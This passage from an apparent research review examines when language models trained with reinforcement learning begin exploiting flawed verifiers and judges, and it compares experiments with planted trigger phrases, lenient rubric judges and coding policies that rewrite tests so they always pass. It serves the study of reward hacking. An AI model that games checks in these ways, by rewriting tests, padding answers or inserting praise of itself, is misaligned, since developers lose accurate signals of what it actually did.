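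The researchers measured exploitation during training. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Subject | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
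| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, 39% of the new credit in medicine was already wrong in the first interval, and in science wrong credit exceeded right credit from the beginning. If skill came first, the share of wrong credit should have started close to zero. The panel's score still rose for a while before levelling off, so the policy was improving and exploiting the judge during the same steps.

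On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Exploitation was present in this run from the first measurement, but someone who saw only the HealthBench scores could easily conclude that the policy had learned medicine for 200 steps and then started exploiting the judge.

With the strong judge, HealthBench scores rose until the last checkpoint, and the wrong share stayed roughly constant. Exploitation had no onset in this pattern. It grew alongside improvement, which was always much larger.

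The measure has two weaknesses. First, two responses to the same question differ even without any training in between, so some of the new credit in each interval is chance, and the first figure of 39% is an uncertain measure of what the policy had learned by then. Second, the wrong share can rise because there are fewer right credits. If one interval brings 39 wrong and 61 right credits and a later one brings 39 wrong and 21 right, the share rises from 39% to 65% with no increase in wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one run per configuration, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same result in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

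The mix of errors hardly changed during training, which also counts against a late discovery. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response had left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a match that was too loose, such as a related concept or just the right topic.

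Before training, the weak judge already gave wrong credit on about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria when it graded the starting model's responses, so the policy didn't need to discover a new exploit. The skill-first argument depends on the policy rarely producing the exploit at first, but here the starting model already produced it often.

The answer also depends on what counts as true reward. When the same three panel models compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78% of medical questions, even over the policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 86%. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. This policy therefore improved throughout training if true reward means meeting the rubric, but ended up worse than it started if it means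 overall quality.

### A true reward that a program can compute

In the runs above, the true reward comes from a better judge or a stricter check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly for every response. The model reads a request for access to a system, described by ten features such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and the rules for allowing or blocking requests. It then explains the decision. The program goes through all 124,416 possible requests, works out which features determine the decision, and scores how well the features cited in the explanation match them.

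The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed versions of this reward. One checks only whether the cited features are *sufficient* to determine the decision. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the policy can get the full reward by citing irrelevant features along with the relevant ones.

| Training reward | True reward at the start | True reward after 150 steps (two seeds) |
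|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.731 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.731 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Genuine improvement was clearly possible, since training with the exact reward improved the same starting model in the same number of steps. With the flawed reward, both runs ended below their starting point. The gap between the flawed reward and the true one widened from the first steps. The paper describes no early rise in true reward, although it gives exact figures only for the start and end of each run. These runs support none of the three skill-first claims.

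Padding is easy to learn because a policy can add features gradually. Early in training, the policy trained on the flawed reward already cited five or six features per explanation, and by the end it cited 7.5 with one seed and 8.6 with the other. The policy trained on the exact reward ended up citing about four. The flawed reward also gives partial credit, so adding one irrelevant feature can raise the score a little. Learning to output only "{" is very different, because nothing between a worked solution and a single symbol earns extra reward.

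The researchers repeated the comparison ten more times in different software, varying the model, numerical precision, random seed and other settings. In all ten, the flawed reward led to lower true reward than the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. These comparisons are between two policies at the end of training, so they can't settle whether true reward rose first within a run.

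The results for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, fit the skill-first view in a different way. When trained on the flawed reward, it lost almost no true reward if it started out weak (0.017, standard error 0.039), but lost 0.087 (standard error 0.031) after longer preparatory fine-tuning. The paper concludes that a policy needs some competence before the exploit does damage. This is plausible, but the two losses differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The weaker model also cited more and more irrelevant features when training continued to 300 steps, so it was learning to pad even though its true reward hadn't suffered.

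### Why late exploits may not start late

A curve that shows true reward rising first doesn't show when the first exploit occurred. For example, the policy writes the exploit from the start of this section once in 100,000 responses, and training could double that frequency every 35 steps from the beginning.

| Step | Frequency of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 200 | 0.05% |
| 350 | 1% |
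| 430 | 5% |
| 535 | 40% |

On a plot, this exploit is invisible for 350 steps and then takes over within the next 200. By the 5-point threshold that Lyu and colleagues use, exploitation begins around step 430, close to where the rewards separated in the main mathematics run, even though nothing changed at that step. Steady growth alone can produce a takeover that looks sudden, although real training would be less regular, especially while the exploit is so rare that some steps contain no instances of it.

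Skill dominates the early part of the plot because it started out far more common, even though training increased the exploit much faster throughout. If the share of correct responses goes from 40% to 80% over the first 350 steps, correct responses start 40,000 times as common as the exploit but double only once, while the exploit doubles ten times. If the policy had written the exploit once in 1,000 responses at the start, the same growth would have brought it to 5% by about step 200.

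This distinction may not matter much to a developer choosing a checkpoint. At step 300 in this example, fewer than 1 in 200 responses would be exploits, and the policy would have gained most of its skill. But when exploits take over depends on the starting frequency and the growth rate, so they can take over late even if reinforcement learning has no general tendency to teach skill first.

A defender of the skill-first view can fairly object that the rubric and padding runs were poor tests of it, because the starting models already produced the exploitable behaviour. But this objection narrows the view to a claim that skill should come first when the exploit is rare at the start and honest progress is possible. The mathematics and logic runs fit that claim, and the other two don't contradict it. To predict whether skill or exploitation will come first in a new run, a developer would need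 to know how often the starting model produces the trigger and how quickly training reinforces it.

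## The case that the order depends on the exploit and the task

If an exploit takes over late because its trigger started out rare, the timing reflects that exploit more than it reflects reinforcement learning in general. A different exploit on the same task could just as well take over before the policy learns genuine skill. On this conditional view, the order should depend mostly on how often the starting model already produces the trigger, whether responses with the trigger tend to be right or wrong, and how much reward the policy can earn by solving the task.

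Ordinary training runs are poor tests of this, because the exploit, the task and the policy all differ from one run to the next. The best evidence comes from researchers who built the flaw themselves and could change one thing at a time.

### One task, several errors

Egashira and colleagues trained policies on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers started with a correct verifier and added errors of their choice. Training lasted up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step. They sort the outcomes by comparing true reward with a run that used the correct verifier:

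- **Delay:** true reward rises more slowly but ends at about the same level.
- **Plateau:** true reward rises but levels off well below the clean run.
- **Collapse:** true reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives the chance that a single response to a new problem is correct (*pass@1*).

| Wrong responses the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
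| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while accepting only those that contained "python" lowered it by 85. The three kinds of outcome were the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

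The two trigger words had such different effects because the policies also changed the rest of their answers. Chatty models open worked solutions with "Certainly", and the policy that learned to use the word then did mostly correct arithmetic. The policy rewarded for "python" learned to write some code and then make up its output.

Near misses are the hardest case for the skill-first view. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. Nearly all the rewards in a group were then equal, so the advantages were zero and little learning signal remained. Most of the genuine improvement must therefore have come in the same 50 steps as the exploitation. If the verifier accepted practically everything by the end, the hack share was one minus true reward, or about 31% for Qwen and 46% for OLMo. True reward never fell, so a plot of it alone would show a policy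 that improved and then stopped improving.

It's also doubtful how much new skill the Qwen plateaus reflect. Lowering the sampling *temperature*, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, is enough to raise the starting model's pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" scores only 11 points higher than that. OLMo's gain is more convincing, because a lower temperature raises its starting model only to 28.3%.

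### Triggers that accompany right or wrong answers

To explain why one word led to a plateau and the other to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. Take all responses that contain the trigger t and call this set S_t. Give each response y_i the advantage A\* that it would have had under a correct verifier, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

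Suppose four of eight responses are correct. Under a correct verifier, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in two correct responses and one wrong one, C(t) is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears in one correct response and two wrong ones, C(t) is about −0.33. When C(t) is positive, rewarding the trigger also rewards correct work to some extent.

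The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the starting model and picked out three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 OLMo policies, each against a verifier that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training | What the policy learned |
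|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition, in mostly sound solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in mostly sound solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |

Helpful phrases spread whether they were frequent or rare, and led to a plateau. Harmful phrases led to collapse if they were frequent and died out if they were rare.

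It is odd that a harmful phrase can die out, because the verifier accepts every response that contains "let me verify", so the phrase never has a negative advantage. Egashira and colleagues attribute its decline to the lack of support from correct answers. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If about 16% of OLMo's other responses are correct at the start, a phrase in 5.9% of responses accounts for a little over a quarter of what the verifier accepts. The remaining accepted responses are correct solutions without the phrase, and reinforcing them probably makes the policy use the phrase's style less. A phrase in 12.8% of responses accounts for nearly half of what the verifier accepts, which may be enough for it to take over.

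Only the runs with rare and harmful phrases roughly fit the skill-first view, and in those runs the policy never started using the exploit. But "rare" here means about one response in 20, which is 5,000 times as common as an exploit that the policy writes once in 100,000 responses. A better example of a rare trigger is the word "python" for an instruction-tuned model that never wrote it during training. The model's true reward followed much the same curve as with a correct verifier.

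The same instruction-tuned model did worse than the base models when the verifier accepted near misses. Its true reward collapsed at nearly every tolerance the researchers tried, while the base models' true reward only plateaued, so the outcome depended on the policy as well as the verifier's error. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

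The order also depends on how reliably the exploit works. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time instead of always, Qwen's true reward fell at first, as if heading for collapse, but began to recover after about step 100. This is the reverse of the rise-and-fall curve. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. Differences in expected reward would explain these results. An honestly trained Qwen solves about 86% of the problems, so solving them can eventually yield more reward than an exploit that works 80% of the time, but not more than one that always works.

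### Onsets from step 68 to step 478

In practice, developers rely on judge models for open-ended tasks, which are very different from arithmetic with trigger words. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on such tasks in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy eight times in an environment called CHERRL, which they also used to test an automated hacking detector.

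In each run, one judge scored the response against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The feature was certain words, a certain format, a tone of well-wishing, or praise of the response itself. The researchers tried all four on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. They treated the rubric score without the bonus as the true reward, although a judge model produced that score too.

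The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature have both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common resulting step. The bonus thresholds correspond to 16% to 24% of responses earning the bonus, so exploitation is well under way by the recorded onset.

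They suspected that a policy finds a feature sooner if it tends to occur in good responses. To measure this, they used the *odds ratio* between the feature and success at the task, calculated over the first 60 steps. If s is the share of successful responses that have the feature, and f the share of failed responses that have it, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{f/(1-f)}$$

If a fifth of successful responses and a third of failed ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the odds ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

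| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | none | – |
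| HealthBench | Format | – | none | – |

On HealthBench, exploitation began at step 68 in one run, at step 460 in another, and not at all in a third, even though the policy, the questions and the size of the bonus were the same each time. This variation is hard to reconcile with a general rule about when exploitation starts relative to skill.

The link with the odds ratio is much less certain. Onsets tend to come later when the odds ratio is lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83, but there are only six points. Random ordering would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The two self-praise runs also have the two lowest odds ratios and the two latest onsets. Without them, the correlation is only −0.4.

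Wang and colleagues found the same relationship with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but those runs reuse the same features, so they don't add independent cases. The 60-step window is a particular problem for the tone run because it ends only eight steps before the onset. The policy may already have been learning the exploit while the researchers measured the odds ratio.

An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to find in time. Frequency could also explain some of the other delays.

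After the onset, most features spread quickly, gaining at least 40% over the next 100 steps. But the format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the starting model to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. So a policy can find an exploit and still be slow to adopt it because the exploit is hard to carry out.

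The late exploit did more damage than the early ones. On a HealthBench evaluation, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The policies that exploited tone and words early finished at 43.2 and 44.4, while the one that discovered self-praise at step 460 finished at 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage to the policies trained on VerInstruct. This fits the idea behind conditional advantage, that a feature associated with bad work takes longer to spread than one associated with good work, but displaces more skill when it does.

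Rare harmful phrases died out in the arithmetic experiments, but self-praise eventually took over in CHERRL. The two reward schemes probably explain the difference. When the verifier only marks responses right or wrong, a correct response already gets the full reward, so a trigger adds less as the policy improves. Once the policy solves 90% of problems without the trigger, the trigger can add at most 0.1 to its average reward. The CHERRL bonus always added 0.5, even to the reward for a perfect answer, so getting better at the task never reduced the gain from the exploit.

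### When honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied what happens when a policy can earn very little by solving the task. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The policy had permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt did not encourage this.

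Both models went through the same three phases, with five random seeds each:

1. **Failed exploitation (about steps 0 to 10).** Many responses rewrote the tests from the very first step. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still checked for something that the policy's own code got wrong.
2. **Honest attempts (about steps 10 to 25).** The policy mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
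3. **Successful exploitation (from about step 25).** The policy went back to rewriting the tests, now in a way that meant they couldn't fail, and this soon dominated.

At the end of training, Phi-4-mini with the same permission exploited the tests on 99.9% of new problems, and Llama did so on 78.9%. Without the permission, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9%, while policies trained without it solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

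Whether skill came first in these runs depends on what one counts. Counting only accepted errors excludes failed exploit attempts, so the hack share takes off only after the honest phase and the runs look more or less skill-first. But this measure misses the first phase, in which the policy tried to exploit the tests, and failed, before it did much else. The honest phase was also short, at about 15 steps of 256 responses, and produced few correct solutions.

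Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase made the later exploit possible by teaching the policy what kind of output passes. If so, learning a little skill first would be a cause of exploitation. They didn't test this, though, and a simpler possible explanation is that a few responses successfully rewrote the tests from the beginning. These may have become more common unnoticed while the failed attempts disappeared.

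They tested the role of honest reward in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit during the run. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. Second, they kept these easier problems and capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought the exploit back earlier. This second test is good causal evidence because the problems and the exploit stayed the same as the cap changed.

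One reason this matters so much may be that the GRPO formula gives a successful exploit more reinforcement on problems where the verifier accepts few other responses. Lyu and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their policies exploited the judges only on hard maths problems.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier training problems slowed exploitation in another coding environment, made it less common and protected the gains in performance. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps didn't significantly change the hack rate or performance. At least in that environment, the good supply of honest reward from easier problems lowered the level at which exploitation settled and didn't just delay it.

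The skill-first view therefore requires the policy to have enough skill early on to compete with the exploit. If the policy can solve many of the problems, honest responses may keep an exploit rare for the whole run. But an exploit has little competition when the policy can solve hardly any of them, and the policy may then learn genuine skill only briefly or not at all.

### Flaws that nobody planted

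An obvious objection is that the researchers made the exploits easy to find. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that the starting model already used in at least 5% of its responses. Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for features that their policy could mostly produce on request. Wu and Tang granted access that a developer would normally withhold. They acknowledge that production systems don't usually work this way, and that restricting permissions would be a simpler fix than their proposed training method. So the experiments show that the order can change with the exploit, but not how often exploits appear early in ordinary training.

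Policies also exploit judges with no planted flaw, and the results vary there too. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary 30-billion-parameter judge, using ten random seeds. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, a set of competition problems, and three of ten collapsed on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Gupta and Joshi say the collapse on MATH took about 170 of the 500 steps, although this may not hold for every seed.

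"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these runs, because Li, Wu and Liu use it for any run in which the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000, or 2.5%. The average was 655 but the median was 168, so a few very bad runs account for most of the total. Half of the runs ended with very short responses, which is a more serious sign.

Changing the judge or the policy changed the outcome:

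- With a different judge, all five runs collapsed.
- With a third judge that had a known weakness, the small policy never found it and didn't collapse.
- With the original judge and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong responses in each of three runs, and the policy solved more problems.

The conditional view would predict this result, and nobody planted the exploit. But the result also shows how much depends on chance, because the ten MATH runs split evenly despite having the same policy, judge and problems. The experiment didn't measure how common the exploit was at the start or whether it occurred alongside correct work, so the results don't show which condition made the difference.

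Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from a much wider set of experiments. They found that the structure of a verifier's errors determines the kind of outcome training has, while the error rate mostly determines how harmful that outcome is. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, a judge accepted certain generic opening phrases as answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as a single such phrase.

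They name three things that decide how a policy responds to verifier errors: whether the policy can trigger the error, whether the starting model is inclined to, and the training set-up, including the supply of honest reward. The planted experiments varied similar conditions. The evidence comes from many studies, but they cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

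### Whether the conditions can predict the order

The claim that the order depends on the exploit and the task can explain any result after the fact. To be useful, it must predict which exploits will appear early, and so far it does this only roughly.

How often the starting model produces the exploit isn't enough to predict when exploitation will begin during training. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict this onset before training starts, reports that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. It also reports that the same starting policy can have very different onsets if the researchers change the curriculum, the learning rate or the number of responses they sample.

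Of these, the learning rate poses the least difficulty for the skill-first view. A lower rate should also slow the learning of genuine skill, so the onset of exploitation can shift by hundreds of steps without any change in the order. A change of curriculum, however, can change the order, because it can alter how much reward is available through genuine skill.

Conditional advantage is a better predictor, because Egashira and colleagues measured it before training and it separated most of the plateaus from the collapses. But developers can measure it only for a known trigger that the starting model produces reasonably often. The sample of 10,240 responses contained at least 500 examples of each phrase. An exploit that the policy writes once in 100,000 responses would appear, on average, 0.1 times in a sample of that size. A developer would need about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance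 of seeing that exploit at least once, and would still have to recognise it.

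## The case that exploits are inherited from the starting model

On the conditional view, how often the starting model produces an exploit is one of several influences on how training affects that exploit. On the inherited view, it is nearly the only influence, because training makes accepted responses more common without changing the starting proportion of correct answers to exploits among them. Correct answers and exploits would then increase together from the first step, so neither would come first.

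### Why equally rewarded answers keep their odds

The argument starts from training with a KL penalty. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀, the quantity to maximise on each prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show, the best possible policy is

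$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They read this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the ratio of two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the verifier accepts both responses, their rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

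Suppose that on some prompt the starting model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted error 2% of the time. The optimum for different penalties is then:

| Penalty strength β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 39.5% | 3.9% | 56.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 6.1% | 32.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 88.8% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.09 |
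| Approaching 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 0.09 |

Correct answers outnumber accepted errors 10 to 1 at every penalty strength. True reward rises to about 91% as the penalty weakens, without falling later. If we swap the starting rates, so that the model gives a correct answer 2% of the time and an accepted error 20% of the time, the policy ends up exploiting the verifier in 91% of its responses. It would look as if it had learned to cheat, but the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers is still 10 to 1, as it was before training. True reward still rises on this prompt, from 2% to 9%.

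The rows are separate optima, not steps in a single run. But Li and colleagues note in *Wrong the Same Way* that the odds also stay fixed throughout training if every update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities.

Experiments can test two predictions of the inherited view. Under pure reweighting, the hack share on each prompt should stay constant, and true reward should never fall, even after an initial rise, because every accepted response becomes more common on every prompt.

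The argument covers only responses with equal rewards, so it applies poorly to graded rewards. In the CHERRL experiments, a response with the chosen feature earned an extra 0.5. With β = 0.1, that bonus would multiply the response's odds against an otherwise equal one by e⁵, or about 148.

### Why the overall share can still move

Even with fixed odds on every prompt, the overall hack share can drift, because training changes how much each prompt counts towards it. Li and colleagues give a formula for the total change when training pushes acceptance towards 100% everywhere. If a is the starting acceptance rate on a prompt and q the hack share there, the change is

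$$\Delta q_{\text{pooled}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{mean}(a)}$$

with the covariance and mean taken over prompts. For the earlier example of two prompts with hack shares of 0.1 and 0.6 and starting acceptance rates of 0.80 and 0.10, it gives a rise of 0.19. The overall share drifts upwards whenever the prompts that the model rarely passes are also the ones where its passes tend to be wrong, which is probably common.

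The rate of exploitation among all responses is even less informative, since it more than quadruples in the table. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and associates reinforcement learning with substantially higher hacking rates. This is evidence that training affects exploitation, but reweighting with fixed odds could also raise the rate.

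### Leaky tests and a flat hack share

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks with two different verifiers. One verifier used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds and 400 steps for each verifier. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criterion for a harmful effect before seeing the data.

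The weak tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stronger tests. On held-out tasks scored with the stronger tests, the policies trained on the weak tests were 0.20 points behind those trained on the stronger ones, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. So the weak tests inflated the training score with little or no measurable loss of skill.

The hack share also barely changed. Averaged over quarters of the run, it went from 14.5% to 15.2%, well within the noise. Training did have opportunities to reinforce hacks. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted response, every accepted response was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stronger tests.

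Two further checks suggest that the errors came from the starting model:

- Before training, Zhang sampled 16 responses per task and recorded what fraction of the passing ones failed the stronger tests. The rank correlation between this fraction and the task's hack share during training was 0.80.
- Zhang then sampled the untrained models again on 11 tasks where the weak tests kept rewarding the same wrong output. On 9 of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained ones' (7 of 11 with a different way of averaging).

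Zhang also ran DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B for 800 steps, with three seeds each. In both models, genuine passes kept rising, while false positives did not grow as a share of accepted responses. The result is solid for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but the test on Llama-3.2-1B would miss a rise of about four points over the whole run 63% of the time.

These runs used no KL penalty, so the formula didn't guarantee a flat share, and finding one is good evidence for the inherited view. But the stronger tests also make mistakes, which weakens this evidence. Zhang's audit found that only about 48% of the false positives were wrong programs, though Zhang still found no growth when looking at those alone. In the main experiment, the policies also improved by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP, so they may not have had much chance to change their mix of errors.

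The more important limit is the kind of exploit available. On the task that supplied the most false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. The policy had no single exploit to learn, and none that would carry over to the next task.

### An exploit that works on every problem

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds its environment around an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The verifier runs the returned test, so the model can pass by finding a valid expression, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original problem gives the exact true reward.

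When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to exploit the tests and the other six got better at the game. In the two that exploited the tests, true reward levelled off as exploitation began, so on a plot they appear to have learned skill first.

They then fine-tuned the six resistant models on solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning, keeping only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini did unprompted when it couldn't find an answer. When reinforcement learning began, all six models still exploited the test in almost none of their responses. Exploitation appeared within 100 steps and rose to 80–90% of responses in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

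All six of these had resisted before, so the relevant change is from none of six to two of six. A control run makes the cause clearer. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version they tried. They report this control for only one model.

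The demonstrations seem to have determined the form of the exploit too. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all of its exploits, as the demonstrations had. Qwen2.5-3B, which found an exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

So far this supports inheritance, at least in the sense that what a model is like before reinforcement learning can determine whether it exploits the verifier. But the two models that exploited heavily contradict both predictions of fixed odds. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test in 96% of its responses. Even if exploits made up 5% of its accepted responses at the start, that share would have had to rise to at least 96%. The ratio of exploits to other accepted responses would then have gone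 from 1:19 to at least 24:1, an increase of about 450-fold. Pooling over prompts can't explain this, because true reward also fell in both models, and reweighting at fixed odds never makes correct answers rarer.

Another experiment supports this view. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. More cheating in the data led to earlier exploitation in all three models and to a higher final rate of exploitation in two. But Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploitation rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, so the data affected only how fast it got there. If training had preserved the odds, its three runs should have ended as far apart as they began.

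A seeded exploit also doesn't always spread. Llama-3.1-8B was exposed to the same 1.2% of cheating solutions as the other models but hardly ever exploited the test. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test it.

### What gradient steps do to the odds

These departures occur partly because ordinary training doesn't have to reach the formula's optimum. Many runs have no KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without one, the objective doesn't depend on the starting model. A policy that always answers correctly and one that always writes an error the verifier accepts both earn the maximum reward, so the objective favours neither.

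*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that we should expect training to stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. If we discard the starting model's rejected responses and rescale the probabilities of the rest, we get the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those with perfect verifier reward. The paper proves that, under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the nearest such policy that the network can represent. Training would then preserve the relative odds of the accepted responses as far as the network allows.

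The proof treats training as repeated rounds of full reweighting and refitting, however, and small gradient steps behave differently. Li and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single prompt where each response has its own adjustable parameter. For two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, and a total acceptance probability V,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

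The right-hand side is positive when π₁ is larger, so whichever accepted response starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other. This is because each response's parameter changes in proportion to how often the policy produces that response.

We can follow the earlier example under this rule, treating the correct answer, the accepted error and the rejected answer as one response each:

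| Total accepted | True reward, starting from 20% correct and 2% accepted errors | True reward, starting from 2% correct and 20% accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 88.3% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6% |

On the first prompt, the hack share falls from 0.09 to less than 0.01. On the second, where the exploit was ten times as common as the correct answer from the beginning, true reward rises slightly and then falls. The starting model still determines which answer becomes dominant, but the ratio between the two answers is no longer fixed.

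This effect can't explain how a rare exploit overtakes a common correct answer, as "{" did in the mathematics runs. Li and colleagues note that an accepted error that starts out less likely than the correct answer can still overtake it under Adam, the optimizer used in most of these experiments. Parameters shared across prompts can also shift the odds in either direction.

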